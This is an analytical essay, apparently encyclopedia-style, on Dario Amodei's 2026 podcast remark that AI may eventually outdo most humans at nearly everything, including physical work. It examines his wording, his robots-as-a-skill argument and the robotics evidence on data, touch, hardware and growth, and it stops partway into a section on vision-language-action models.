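# Amodei's prediction that AI may become better than humans at almost everything, including physical work

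## What Amodei said and what the words claim

Dario Amodei is the chief executive and a co-founder of Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude. In a podcast released on 24 February 2026, he said that AI may in the long run become better than most people at basically everything, including physical work and the human touch. This covers cooking, plumbing, nursing and all other work that needs hands or a human presence, neither of which a language model on a server has. His one-sentence reason was that building robots is a skill, so AI may make people better at it.

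Amodei studied physics, took a doctorate in biophysics and worked as a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford's medical school. He then worked on AI at the technology companies Baidu and Google before leading research at OpenAI, now best known for ChatGPT. He and several colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic.

His host, Nikhil Kamath, co-founded the Indian stockbroker Zerodha and runs the podcast *People by WTF*. The two talked for a little over an hour in Bangalore, Kamath's home city and a centre of India's IT services industry, on Amodei's second visit to the country. The Free Press Journal's *‘AI Tsunami’ Is Coming; World Dangerously Underprepared* (2026) led with a different line, in which Amodei compared AI to a tsunami that people explain away as a trick of the light. Kamath used the same image in his description of the episode. Roughly two-thirds of the way through, Amodei conceded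 that AI may become better than humans at almost everything.

### The exchange

Kamath had been asking what would become of India's IT firms. He said that a new machine needs an operator, but that the operator matters less over time. In the transcript from The Singju Post (2026), he asks whether the firms that partner with Anthropic today will be like the man behind the steam engine in ten years.

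Amodei granted that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, would automate more and more, and he called this a problem for everyone, including Anthropic. But he thought other "moats", business slang for whatever protects a company from competitors, would grow in importance. One was the physical world, where he said the models had not done much. He expected robotics to happen at some point, but called it "a distinct thing" from what is happening now with AI. Another was people, since many of the IT firms are also consultancies that have relationships with institutions and know how they get things done. He cited Amdahl's law in support, the rule that when only part of a process speeds up, the slow part limits how much faster the whole can get.

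Kamath said he was not sure he fully agreed. If he was already using AI to handle some of his relationships and conversations, he found it plausible that agents would one day maintain most of them. Amodei answered that every chain of companies ends in consumers, who are people. He gave radiology as an example of a job whose most technical part had been automated while demand for the human part remained. He then began to qualify his answer, saying that this might not be true everywhere and that AI might advance, perhaps quickly, in areas where it had not yet done so.

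At this point Amodei asked himself whether AI would "be better than us at basically everything", and then whether it would outdo "most humans", including in robotics, work in the physical world and "the human touch". He thought that "possible, maybe even likely". He said this went beyond the "country of geniuses in a data center" he had described elsewhere, because that idea is "purely virtual". But he added that building robots is a skill, so "maybe the AIs will make us better at that as well". He ended as he had begun, with advice to work it out step by step.

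Kamath then turned to India's stock market and asked what opportunities AI held for entrepreneurs, so nobody on the recording asked Amodei how likely he thought this outcome was, when it might happen, or how people getting better at building robots would lead to robots that outperform humans.

Anthropic was then beginning to work with most or all of the big Indian IT companies, as Amodei had mentioned earlier in the conversation. He had a commercial reason to reassure them, and he spent several minutes doing so. His passing remark that AI may become better than humans at almost everything undercuts that reassurance, which is some reason to think he meant it. It is not a strong reason, because the head of an AI company also gains when people believe that AI will eventually do everything.

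Amodei had offered Kamath two moats, the physical world and human relationships, and then said AI might take over both. This is consistent if he thinks the moats are temporary, as he seems to. Later in the interview he still pointed young Indians towards both areas.

### The wording

Firstpost's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI may outperform humans* (2026) is among the reports that quote Amodei as saying "at almost everything". The Singju Post's transcript has "basically everything", as does the shorter quotation in Stellar Moments' *The AI Tsunami Is Here and Society Isn't Ready* (2026). These two sources also agree on "the human touch" and "possible, maybe even likely". "Almost everything" is a fair paraphrase of Amodei's words, but not a direct quotation.

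Firstpost reports Amodei's words loosely in other places too. In its version, he says that as AI goes from doing 95 percent of a task to 99 percent, the human role narrows but "becomes even more important". In the transcript he says nearly the reverse, that at 99 percent "it becomes harder" for the human contribution to count. Firstpost also opens by saying that AI could "soon" surpass humans in almost every domain, though Amodei was talking about the long run. The summary in Flecto's *The AI Tsunami is Here & Society Isn't Ready* (2026) wrongly treats his answer as unhedged and limited to cognitive work, when he hedged it twice and explicitly mentioned the physical world.

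The fullest transcript, from The Singju Post, is probably not word-perfect either. TeamDay's *Dario Amodei* quotes other passages from the same conversation with a stray "like" and run-on sentences, so The Singju Post seems to have tidied his speech. Small words such as "yeah" or "even" therefore can't support much interpretation. The main phrases are more reliable because they appear in two versions, although both could have started from the same automatic captions. Only The Singju Post has Amodei begin with "us" and then switch to "most humans"; in the Stellar Moments version, he goes straight to "most humans".

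### The qualifiers

**"In the long run."** Amodei gave no date, but his earlier use of the phrase shows the order in which he expects things to happen. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, his October 2024 essay on what could go right with AI, he expected people to keep an advantage in the physical world "for a significant time". The human economy might therefore continue to make sense a little past the point where AI beats the best experts at intellectual work. In the long run, he wrote, AI would become so effective and so cheap that this would no longer hold. The podcast remark was therefore not a new position, and for him the "long run" begins some time after AI has overtaken people at intellectual work.

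"Better than us" could mean better than anyone alive, while "better than most humans" means better than a bit more than half of humanity. How demanding the second standard is depends on the task. It is low for skilled work such as surgery, which most humans cannot perform at all. A machine could operate better than most humans and still be worse than every working surgeon. The standard is high for ordinary tasks such as folding laundry, climbing stairs in the dark or calming a frightened child, because nearly every adult is competent at them.

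A machine could be "better than most humans at basically everything" and still be worse than every person at that person's own job. Imagine a hundred people with a hundred different trades, each better than the machine at their own trade and worse than it at the other ninety-nine. The machine is then better than 99 percent of these people at any given trade, and better than any given person at 99 percent of the trades. The real world is not this neat, but a listener who takes the remark as a forecast that machines will outdo people at their own jobs has added something to it, because that forecast compares machines with the people who do each job rather than with most humans.

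Amodei sets a much higher bar for intellectual work, where his standard is a Nobel Prize winner or the most capable humans in the world. He may expect less of machines in the physical world, but it seems more likely that he was speaking spontaneously and had no threshold in mind.

**"Basically everything."** The word "basically" allows exceptions, but Amodei said that the physical world, robotics and the human touch were not among them. He named those three because they are the exceptions a listener would think of. By "the human touch" he presumably meant dealing with people, not the sense of touch, since he had just talked about a radiologist who walks a patient through a scan. He did not address the separate question of whether a machine can be better at something that people value because a person does it.

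He also said "better", not "cheaper", so a robot that irons shirts better than people do would count towards the prediction even if it cost fifty dollars a shirt, though very few people would use it.

**"Possible, maybe even likely."** Calling something possible is a very weak claim, while "likely" normally means more probable than not. By adding "maybe even," Amodei indicates that he thinks the probability may be above one half. He gave no number. The phrase is consistent with an estimate a little under fifty percent or a fair way over it, but not with confidence that it will happen or a belief that it is only a remote possibility.

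The "us" in "make us better at that" means people, and "that" means building robots. Amodei described human engineers building better robots with AI's help. He did not describe AI systems designing and manufacturing robots without people, although many people would hear it that way, and he has allowed for something close to it in writing. He also qualified the sentence with "maybe." The reason he gave is therefore more modest than his conclusion, since AI could make robot engineers much more productive and still leave the robots clumsier than a ten-year-old.

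On the weakest reading of his words, Amodei is committed only to a real chance that machines will at some unspecified time do nearly any task better than the typical person, and that AI may help people build them. This is hard to refute, because one would have to show that some large class of human abilities is permanently out of a machine's reach, for instance because of physics or because people specifically want a human being. A decade of disappointing robots would not count against it.

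On the strongest reading, Amodei's words mean that AI will more likely than not surpass even specialists in physical and personal work within the working lives of the 25-year-olds on whose behalf Kamath was asking, and that AI will do much of the work needed to get there. This claim would be in doubt if robots improved little while the AI that helps build them improved a great deal, or if robots stopped improving at the level of a slow novice.

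The text supports a reading between the strong and weak ones, closer to the weak one. Taken literally, Amodei gives roughly even odds, with no deadline, that machines will outperform an ordinary person at nearly every task, including physical and personal ones. This is still a big claim. If it came true, someone who wanted a task done well would seldom have a reason to choose an average human, apart from cost or a preference for a human. The claim is also easier to accept without a date, and much of the disagreement about remarks like this one is probably about timing.

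### Beyond the "country of geniuses"

When Amodei said that his prediction went further than the country of geniuses, he was comparing it with something he had defined fairly carefully. *Machines of Loving Grace* uses the phrase as a summary of what he calls "powerful AI", and Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, repeated the whole definition a month before the podcast. It has six parts:

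- The AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, among them biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. Intelligence here means general problem-solving ability.
- It can use everything that a person working remotely can use: text, audio, video, mouse and keyboard, and the internet. It can order materials or direct an experiment, and it does all such things more skilfully than the most capable humans.
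- It works by itself on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, and asks for clarification when it needs to, as a good employee would.
- It has no body, but it can control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. In theory it could also design robots or equipment for its own use.
- The computers that trained it can run millions of copies of it, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though the physical world may hold it back.
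- The copies can work separately on unrelated tasks or together on one.

In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that such a system would probably arrive if the steady gains from adding computing power continued for only another year or two.

"Purely virtual", his description on the podcast, is a little too simple for this definition, because the fourth part lets the AI steer robots. It may even steer them very well, since the second part covers any remote operation that a person could carry out through a computer, at better than the best human level. People already operate machines remotely with a camera feed and a set of controls, so on a strict reading the AI would be better at this than any of them. If that is right, a country of geniuses would already have much of the skill that physical work takes. But it could only use the robots someone had built, and their number,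 hands and sensors would limit the work it could do.

Amodei qualifies the essay's line about design with "in theory" and puts it after the line on control, almost as an afterthought. But that line describes AI as the robot's designer, whereas the podcast sentence describes AI as helping human designers. The two statements range from an engineer with a good assistant to a system that equips itself, and Amodei has not said which end his long-run prediction needs. The sentence he spoke on the podcast requires only the engineer with an assistant.

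His definition also differs from the usual ones for artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a term Amodei avoids because he finds it imprecise and loaded with science fiction and hype. An AI that did every desk job better than anyone alive but could not load a dishwasher would meet some of these definitions and not others. *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper from Google DeepMind, rates systems on non-physical tasks and argues that physical ability should not be a requirement, so this AI would more than qualify. It would also meet nearly all of Amodei's definition of powerful AI. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", so whether the AI qualifies depends on how much valuable work is done at desks and how that value is measured. Physical work counts under this definition, but a system could leave much of it undone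 and still qualify. Robin Pomeroy, who hosts a podcast for the World Economic Forum, introduced AGI as AI that is "smarter than humans at just about everything", which resembles Amodei's remark to Kamath, except that being smarter does not require physical skill. The AI plainly fails the standard in Amodei's remark, which includes physical work. A company could therefore be right to announce AGI under most of these definitions without settling whether Amodei's prediction is true.

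### Robots and the models that move them

People use the word "robot" for anything from a factory arm to a chatbot. Here it means a physical machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them without step-by-step human control. A vacuum cleaner that steers itself around a sofa is a robot in this sense. Even an advanced surgical machine is not if its every movement follows a surgeon's hands, because the surgeon supplies the skill.

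A robot has sensors, such as cameras and gauges that measure the angle of each joint, and it has motors. Between them sits the control policy, the program or trained network that turns what the robot senses into its next movement. Engineers often write it as a function:

a = π(o)

Here o is the observation, meaning everything the sensors report at that moment, a is the action, and π (pi) is the policy. Suppose a robot is reaching for a cup. The policy takes in the camera image and the arm's position and outputs a small movement towards the cup. The arm moves, the image changes, and the policy runs again on the new image, many times a second, until the fingers close. If the cup slips, the next observation shows it slipping, and a good policy will respond instead of continuing to lift an empty hand.

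Engineers can write a policy by hand, which works well when the same part always arrives in the same place, as on an assembly line. An untidy kitchen presents too many situations to write rules for. Engineers can instead train a network, for example on recordings of people steering the robot through the task, so that it learns which movements go with which observations.

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a trained network of this kind that also takes an instruction in words. It receives camera images and a sentence such as "put the cup in the sink", and outputs robot movements. In the notation above, the policy becomes a = π(o, l), where l is the instruction. VLAs are attractive because one model can in principle do many tasks, including some it wasn't trained on in exactly that form, by connecting the words and the image to movements it has learned. Its training has to include robot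 data, which are records of what a robot sensed and how it moved.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. People use these models to write, program and do research. Amodei was presumably thinking of models like these when he told Kamath that "the models" had not done a lot in the physical world.

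A frontier model can contribute to robotics in two ways. It can control the robot, either by choosing the movements itself or by giving instructions to a VLA that does. It can also help engineers develop the robot by writing software, designing parts and diagnosing faults, such as a gripper that drops things. Amodei's one-sentence reason is about helping engineers, but his conclusion is about what the robot can do, and somebody still has to produce a control policy that works where the robot is used. He did not explain why he called robotics distinct from current AI, but one plausible reason is the difference in available training data. The internet has plenty of text, images and code for a frontier model to learn from, but very few recordings of what a robot's joints and sensors registered while it washed a cup, and people mostly have to make those recordings one at a time.

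## The argument that building robots is a skill

Amodei gave one sentence of reasoning for his prediction, and most of the argument is missing from it. Written out in full, it might run like this:

1. AI will match the best people at technical skills.
2. Designing, building and controlling robots are technical skills.
3. Robots fall short of people mainly because nobody is yet skilled enough at making and controlling them.
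4. So AI will lead to robots that match people at physical work.

Amodei states the first premise in *Machines of Loving Grace*, which lists engineering among the fields where powerful AI would outdo a Nobel Prize winner. He states the second in the podcast transcript of People by WTF's *The AI Tsunami Is Here*, where he says building robots is "a skill, it's something you can do". His argument also needs the third premise, but he did not state it to Kamath. Someone who rejects it can agree that AI will be an excellent robot engineer and still expect clumsy robots, just as the world has excellent oncologists and still has cancer.

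Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. If skill is the main thing that robots lack, AI removes the main obstacle but leaves others. Robots would match people only if those obstacles were small, or if AI could reduce them too.

### What he has said at greater length

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei considers the hope that people who lose desk jobs will find physical work, but he is "not sure how safe this is". He writes that machines already do a lot of physical labour, such as manufacturing, and will soon do more, such as driving. Powerful AI could also "accelerate the development of robots, and then control those robots". He thinks physical work may protect people for a while, but worries that it won't be for long. Later in the same chapter, he writes without hedging that "in the end AI will be able to do everything".

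This argument is stronger than the one Kamath heard, in which AI only made people better at building robots. But most factory robots repeat one fixed motion, and self-driving cars are meant to avoid contact with things, so neither example is much evidence about hands-on work such as changing a bandage.

Amodei also argues in the essay that gaps in AI's abilities tend to close. After each release, AI companies find out what the model is bad at, collect tasks of that kind and train the next model on them, often within months. His example is image generators that drew hands with the wrong number of fingers. If the same cycle worked for robots, their clumsiness would be temporary too. But robot tasks are harder to collect in large numbers than coding tasks, because somebody has to set up and record each one in a real room.

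In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, an interview from the same month as Kamath's, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei whether a country of geniuses would quickly solve robotics. Patel's reasoning came close to the missing third premise. He argued that people can learn to steer today's robots remotely, which AI models can't yet do productively, so an AI that learned as people do should solve robotics at once. Amodei replied that solving robotics didn't depend on human-like learning. Models might instead generalise from training on many video games, simulated robots or computer screens. Once they had the skills, however they gained them, robotics would be "revolutionized", both in the design of robots, where he expects the models to be much better than people, and in their control.

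For robotics, he also said to "maybe tack on another year or two." Earlier in the interview he had put roughly even odds on a country of geniuses within one to two years, or perhaps one to three. Adding the two estimates puts his hunch for robotics between early 2028 and early 2031. He had just been discussing how long new technology takes to spread and earn money, so it isn't clear whether the extra year or two covers only inventing capable robots or also putting them to work. Either way, his estimate is much sooner than "the long run" suggests.

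### Engineering skill and motor skill

The premise that AI will match the best people at technical skills is well supported where a computer can check the answer. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder (2026) points out that AI systems produce original proofs on long-standing open problems in mathematics, and that researchers at the frontier AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. Binder, a physicist by training who works for the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, makes the fullest recent case that capable AI soon leads to capable robots.

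Amodei told Patel that his small remaining doubt was about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars. Robot hardware is also hard to verify in some ways. A program can calculate whether a mechanical finger will bear a load, but to learn whether it will still close properly after a million grips in a dusty warehouse, engineers mostly run it until it breaks.

"Skill" also means different things in the second premise. Designing a robot is mostly thinking. Building robots in quantity takes factories and suppliers as well as know-how. Controlling a robot is more like riding a bicycle, which people can do without being able to explain how, and someone who understands the mechanics may still ride badly. An AI could be an excellent robot engineer and still have no control policy that can button a shirt. It would have to develop one, and roboticists have found that unexpectedly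 hard for decades.

Moravec's paradox is named after Hans Moravec, a roboticist who described it in the 1980s. Things that people find difficult, such as chess, turned out to be fairly easy for computers, while things that toddlers do without thinking were very hard. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, explains the paradox using the example of picking up a glass in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025). A robot has to perceive exactly where the glass is, bring its fingertips to that spot and close them in the right way. AI beat the world's best Go players years ago, but Goldberg said in September 2025 that no robot could pick up a wine glass or change a light bulb. He presumably meant in an ordinary home, with any glass, since robots do manage such things in demonstrations.

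The usual explanation is evolution. Animals have been moving around and grabbing things for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has built these skills into our nervous systems, so we use them without noticing the work involved. Mathematics is recent, so we have to do it consciously. Amodei made a similar point to Patel, that a human brain starts with much of its wiring in place while a language model starts from random numbers. If that is right, a robot has to learn in training the physical skills that a baby partly inherits.

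The paradox describes what has been hard so far and gives no reason why it must stay hard. Only living creatures could once recognize speech and images well. Binder argues that the methods that worked for those tasks are now working for manual tasks too, and cites robots that fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers.

### Whether the robot's body is good enough

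The best evidence that robots mainly lack skill is how well they work when a person controls them. Binder notes that technicians have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and operators have since used remote machines to build underwater structures and perform surgery. If a person can do good work with a robot arm and a program can't do the same with that arm, the program is what needs improving. Binder also points to amputees who farm and weld with a split hook, which is two rigid fingers on a cable with no sense of touch. He argues that robot hands are already better than that, so hardware "is not the bottleneck".

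This shows that today's robots could do much more than they do, but not that they could do everything a person can. Remote operators are much clumsier than people using their own hands. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Rodney Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson's list of their handicaps. Operators who record training data can't feel forces at the robot's wrist, can do little with its fingers except open and close them, have no sense of touch, and work to a precision of roughly one to three centimetres. That is good enough for handling towels and T-shirts, but a control policy that copied these operators perfectly would have the same limits.

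The hook comparison also makes robots look slightly better equipped than they are. The amputee still has nerves in the shoulder and upper arm, and can feel from the pull of the cable how hard the hook is gripping.

Brooks has built robots for much of his life, first at MIT and then at companies, one of which has put tens of millions of cleaning robots into homes. He says nobody has made jointed fingers that are robust, strong and durable enough for real industrial use. The most common robot hand is still a pair of parallel jaws, a design from the mid-1960s. One speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* makes the same complaint about humanoid robots on sale today, and says they don't match the human hand's touch sensors, precision or range of movement.

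Amodei could answer that designing a better hand is also an engineering skill, so poor hardware is just another lack of skill. This defends the third premise only by making it almost trivial, since any machine that doesn't exist yet is one that nobody has worked out how to make. His argument depends on how much of the missing know-how an AI can work out by thinking, and how much people or machines must first collect from the physical world.

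### The 100,000-year data gap

Goldberg thinks the main thing robots lack is data. In *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, Goldberg (2025) estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and look at all the text and images used to train a large AI model. The largest set of robot recordings reported at the time held about one year's worth, which a fleet of human-operated robots had gathered in under a year. At that pace, Goldberg wrote, a general-purpose robot trained on as much data as ChatGPT would be ready in 100,000 years.

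Goldberg's figure of 100,000 years assumes that data collection never speeds up, and he didn't mean it as a forecast. If people collected one year's worth of data in the first year and doubled the amount every year, the total would pass 100,000 years in the seventeenth year. If the amount grew tenfold every year, the total would pass it in the sixth. A hundred thousand robots working around the clock would record that much in one year, although someone would have to pay for them and find them useful and varied things to do. Nobody knows whether robots need as much data as language models. Goldberg suspects they need more, because physical movement is more complex than text.

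There are three obvious ways to get data without an operator steering every movement, and he finds a problem with each:

- **Simulation.** A computer can generate endless practice, and this works well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips. It works badly for handling objects, because what happens at the point of contact depends on tiny deformations and on friction that varies with microscopic roughness. An error of less than a millimetre can decide whether the robot carries a glass of water or drops it.
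- **Internet video.** YouTube holds about 35,000 years of it, much of it of people cooking, folding and stacking things. But a flat picture doesn't show exactly how the fingers moved in three dimensions, and software can recover those movements only roughly.
- **Robots at work.** This is the best data, but general-purpose robots would have to exist before they could collect it.

Goldberg proposes to solve the last problem by starting with narrow jobs. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, makes machines that sort parcels. Conventional engineering makes them reliable enough to sell, and the data they record as they work improves them and helps with related tasks such as stacking. In four years they sorted more than 100 million parcels and collected 22 years' worth of data. Waymo's robotaxis also improve using data they collect as they work. Goldberg has a business interest in this approach,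 which he discloses. It is also limited, because data from sorting parcels mainly teaches a robot about handling parcels.

Goldberg repeated the argument in January 2026 in an interview, *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026). He agrees with Amodei about where things are heading, accepting that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots and that they will be common some day, but he disagrees about the date. In a UC Berkeley News interview carried by The Robot Report, he said that capable humanoids would not arrive in two, five or even ten years. If he is right, the year or two that Amodei mentioned to Patel is too short, though a prediction with no deadline could still come true.

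### Touch

Brooks argues that companies are recording the wrong thing. His September 2025 post is mainly about the humanoid-robot companies Figure and Tesla, which were planning to teach robots to use their hands by showing them video of people using theirs. He says video leaves out most of what the hand is doing.

His most vivid evidence is a pair of films from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In one, a woman takes seven seconds to remove a match from a box and light it. In the other, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, and the task takes about four times as long. She tries repeatedly to pick up a match, fails to pick up another that has fallen on the table, and fumbles to turn one the right way round before lighting it. She can still see normally and feel forces in her muscles and the rest of her hand. Johansson's earlier research found about 17,000 touch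 receptors in the hairless skin of the hand, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger.

Brooks adds a historical argument. AI learned to handle speech, images and text very well, but in each case engineers first put the raw signal into a form that suited the learning. Much of that preparation came from older technology for storing and sending speech, images and writing so that people elsewhere could understand them. Telephone engineers, for instance, had spent decades finding out which parts of a voice signal a listener needs. There is no comparable tradition for touch, and no standard way to record a touch, send it to someone and play it back. Brooks thinks that without this groundwork, collecting more data won't produce dexterity.

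He also doubts that a control policy in the usual sense is the right thing to learn. People seem to follow a plan, such as picking up the match, turning it and striking it, and to adjust the plan by touch as they go, whereas a policy only reacts.

I find the evidence on touch more convincing than the historical argument. Given enough data, later image models do well with much less built-in structure than the ones Brooks describes. In the match films, numb fingertips slowed the woman down, but she still lit the match in about half a minute. A robot without touch might therefore manage many household tasks slowly and clumsily, which would be useful, but it would still be worse than most humans. Since Amodei predicted that AI would be better, touch matters more to his claim than to the weaker claim that robots will be able to do the work at all.

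Engineers can build touch sensors, and some are trying to collect the missing data. Brooks describes a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT, a glove with a robot hand fixed alongside it. The robot hand copies the wearer's fingers and records what it touches, and the wearer feels some of the resistance in the joints. Brooks considers this an improvement on video but still far from capturing everything a human hand senses. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, in mid-2026, he kept his estimate that dexterous robot hands would not be generally available before 2030. He added that he had seen no solid demonstration of a robot helping an old person get out of bed, wash or use the toilet. Brooks also has a financial stake, because his current company sells wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid robot companies for investors' money.

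### Learning from something other than robots

Amodei's answer to the data problem is that the models may not need much robot data. He told Patel that he based this on how language models developed. GPT-1, an early OpenAI model, learned from a narrow collection of stories and was poor at other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the internet and began to do things that nobody had specifically taught it. For example, given the sizes and prices of some houses, the model would continue the pattern and guess the next price. He expects models that practise on a wide enough range of tasks to pick up new skills in the same way. Playing a video game already involves watching a scene and choosing movements, so steering a robot might be a variation on the same task.

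Binder reaches the same conclusion with a different argument. He suggests that an AI that could do everything people do remotely, including animation and mechanical engineering, would need to control things in real time, reason about space and predict how objects will behave. It would then have the abilities needed to operate a machine.

This seems right for a large part of the job. A robot has to recognise the cup, work out that the sink is behind the chair, and notice that its last attempt failed, and a general model can learn all of that from pictures, text and games. The argument is weakest on physical contact, because no game or spreadsheet contains the force at which a ripe tomato splits. Goldberg says simulators go wrong here too. An AI might write better simulators, but somebody still has to measure the friction they are meant to reproduce. Engineers can partly get round this by training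 a policy on thousands of simulated worlds that differ slightly in friction and weight, so that it copes with whatever the real values are. Amodei also mentioned that a model might learn on the job, working out how to use an unfamiliar robot as people do with a new tool in minutes. An AI that could do so would need far less data in advance, and Goldberg's comparison with language models would no longer be very informative.

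So the third premise is probably true of planning and perception, but doubtful for hands. The obstacles with hands are missing measurements and imperfect sensors. Neither is obviously permanent, but overcoming them will take time in the physical world, however capable the AI is.

### How much faster the work could go

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei himself lists what limits even a very intelligent AI, and the list fits robots well. Experiments run at the speed of the outside world, so engineers can only partly shorten a test of whether a robot's knee joint lasts five years. Some of the data an AI would need doesn't exist. Physical laws cap how much energy a battery of a given weight can hold. People also impose constraints through safety rules, permits and reluctance. In the passage reposted by the blog Brothers Judd, he gives building hardware as an example of a practical limit and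 writes that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". He finds it equally implausible that extra intelligence would add very little. One reader who commented on the essay thought he took the limits too seriously, and asked how anyone could be confident that there was no way to speed up or get around most of them.

Amdahl's law, which Amodei brought up with Kamath to explain why some advantages last, gives a way to put numbers on this. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, was concerned with machines that split a calculation among many processors. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays as it was, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

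S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a new robot takes 100 weeks to develop. Engineers spend 60 of them thinking, which includes designing, programming and analysing results, and 40 making and testing parts. If AI makes the thinking 100 times faster (p = 0.6 and s = 100), the 60 weeks shrink to 0.6, but the other 40 remain. The project then takes 40.6 weeks, which is about 2.5 times faster, and even infinitely fast thinking would only reduce it to 40 weeks.

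The 60 percent is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it. If thinking is 30 percent of the work, the gain is about 1.4 times, and if it is 90 percent, the gain is about 9 times. Anthropic is a real example. Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that some of its engineers no longer wrote any code, but he put the overall gain from coding models at perhaps 15 to 20 percent, up from about 5 percent six months before. That was in AI research, where most experiments run on computers. In robotics, a larger share of the work presumably happens in workshops.

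The slow part of the work could also shrink. If better designs also halved the number of prototypes, the 40 weeks would become 20 and the whole project would go nearly five times faster. Amdahl's law also limits only how fast robots improve, not how capable they can eventually become. If human engineers alone would need 25 years to build a robot as handy as a person, working 2.5 times faster would bring that down to 10. The law is therefore a good reason to doubt that robots will follow powerful AI almost at once, but not that they will follow eventually.

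### Robots that build robots

The calculation changes if robots also take over the slow part. They could make parts, run tests and build factories, and those factories could make more robots. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, described this feedback as the industrial explosion in a 2025 essay of that name. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Forethought researchers Davidson and MacAskill, divides it into three phases. First, AI directs human workers. Then machines make copies of themselves without human labour. Finally, industry builds things atom by atom. Davidson and MacAskill also discuss a case for an economy that eventually doubles every week, and the natural resources that might run short first.

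If the self-copying part of industry starts at a thousandth of the size of today's industry, it has to double about ten times to catch up, since ten doublings would make it 1,024 times larger. That would take about ten years if it doubled every year, or ten weeks if it doubled every week.

Binder has done the most detailed arithmetic. He uses input-output tables, official accounts of what each industry buys from every other, for 402 American industries in 2017. They show, for instance, how much electricity and machinery goes into a given amount of aluminium. From these he calculates how fast the whole system could copy itself if robots replaced the workers and the economy put everything it makes into growing. Output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years with construction delays included. Robots and chips are a small part of the total, so making them ten times more expensive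 hardly changes the result. Today's growth is so much slower mainly because America consumes about four-fifths of what it produces, since more factories would be little use without people to work in them.

Binder expects growth to be slower at the start, with overall production taking several years to double and electricity generation about four, while robot production climbs from almost nothing to tens of millions a year. An economy that put only half its output into growth would double every 20 months. In an interview on Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, he defends roughly yearly doubling even under heavy regulation, and argues that countries that chose to grow slowly would face pressure from those that didn't.

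Many economists don't accept the starting point. Binder complains that a Nobel laureate's widely cited estimate, that AI would add about 1 percent to American GDP over a decade, more or less assumes the technology stays at its 2023 level. Others object that some tasks will always need people. Binder replies that if people had to do one task in twenty, everyone could move to that task and output could still grow twenty-fold before workers ran short. This is Amdahl's limit again, with p at 95 percent. It assumes that displaced workers can do the remaining task, but a retrained accountant, for example, may not be much help repairing robot hands.

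Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that, in the most comparable cases, wars and other sudden surges in demand sped up the growth of production by 1.4 to 2.2 times. The same speed-up would double output of four-legged robots every 5 to 8 months and of more established types every 10 to 16 months. These figures imply present doubling times of roughly 11 and 22 months. Growth at about the speed Binder describes therefore has precedent in robot-making, although it is much easier in one small industry than in steel, power and everything else at once. A new factory takes 10 to 12 months to build in China, or 6 to 9 at best, and more than two years in most Western countries. A Western factory therefore won't copy itself in a year unless robots build much faster than people do.

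None of this makes the premise about hands less doubtful. Binder starts with AI that can do people's intellectual work and assumes it can also run the machinery. If it can't handle a wiring harness or free a jammed part, human workers have to stay in the factory, and the loop runs only as fast as companies can hire and train them. He has a fair reply, which is that factories need so much dexterity today because people designed them around human hands. A robot doesn't have to grip a drill bolted to its arm. Redesigning the work could get robots into most of industry long before they could look after a patient or mend a pipe under an old sink. An industrial explosion could therefore be well under way while Amodei's prediction was still false.

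Amodei expects much slower growth than a yearly doubling. He told Patel that AI might bring economic growth of 10 to 20 percent a year, which would double an economy every four to seven years, and he ruled out 300 percent. Binder counts physical output and Amodei was talking about the whole economy, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but Amodei's allows for many obstacles that could slow the spread of robots even after AI becomes very capable.

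## How well AI models control robots

When Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that models might learn robot skills from video games, simulated robots and computer screens, he had little evidence from actual robots. By the autumn there was a good deal of it. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, in September, and within weeks researchers were using it to steer robot arms from camera images. In some tests it did better than models built only for that task. The results are relevant to the most important premise of his argument, that robots mainly lack skill and that a capable enough AI could supply it.

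### Training on demonstrations

The usual way to get a general-purpose control policy is to train a vision-language-action model (VLA). Developers start with a vision-language model, which has learned from internet data to connect pictures with words. People then steer a robot through many tasks while a computer records the camera images, the instruction and the movement at each moment. The developers train the model further on these recordings until the movement it predicts for each image is close to the operator's, and the robot can then run without an operator.

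Google built the first one, RT-2, in 2023. Williams (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that Google's researchers trained an existing model on 130,000 demonstrations until it could output the gripper's position and rotation as a string of numbers. A Google system from the year before, SayCan, had used a language model only to break a job into steps, such as "obtain a rag", and left other software to carry them out. RT-2 also carried out the steps, which turned out to be the harder part, but its largest version needed four AI chips and managed only one to three commands a second.

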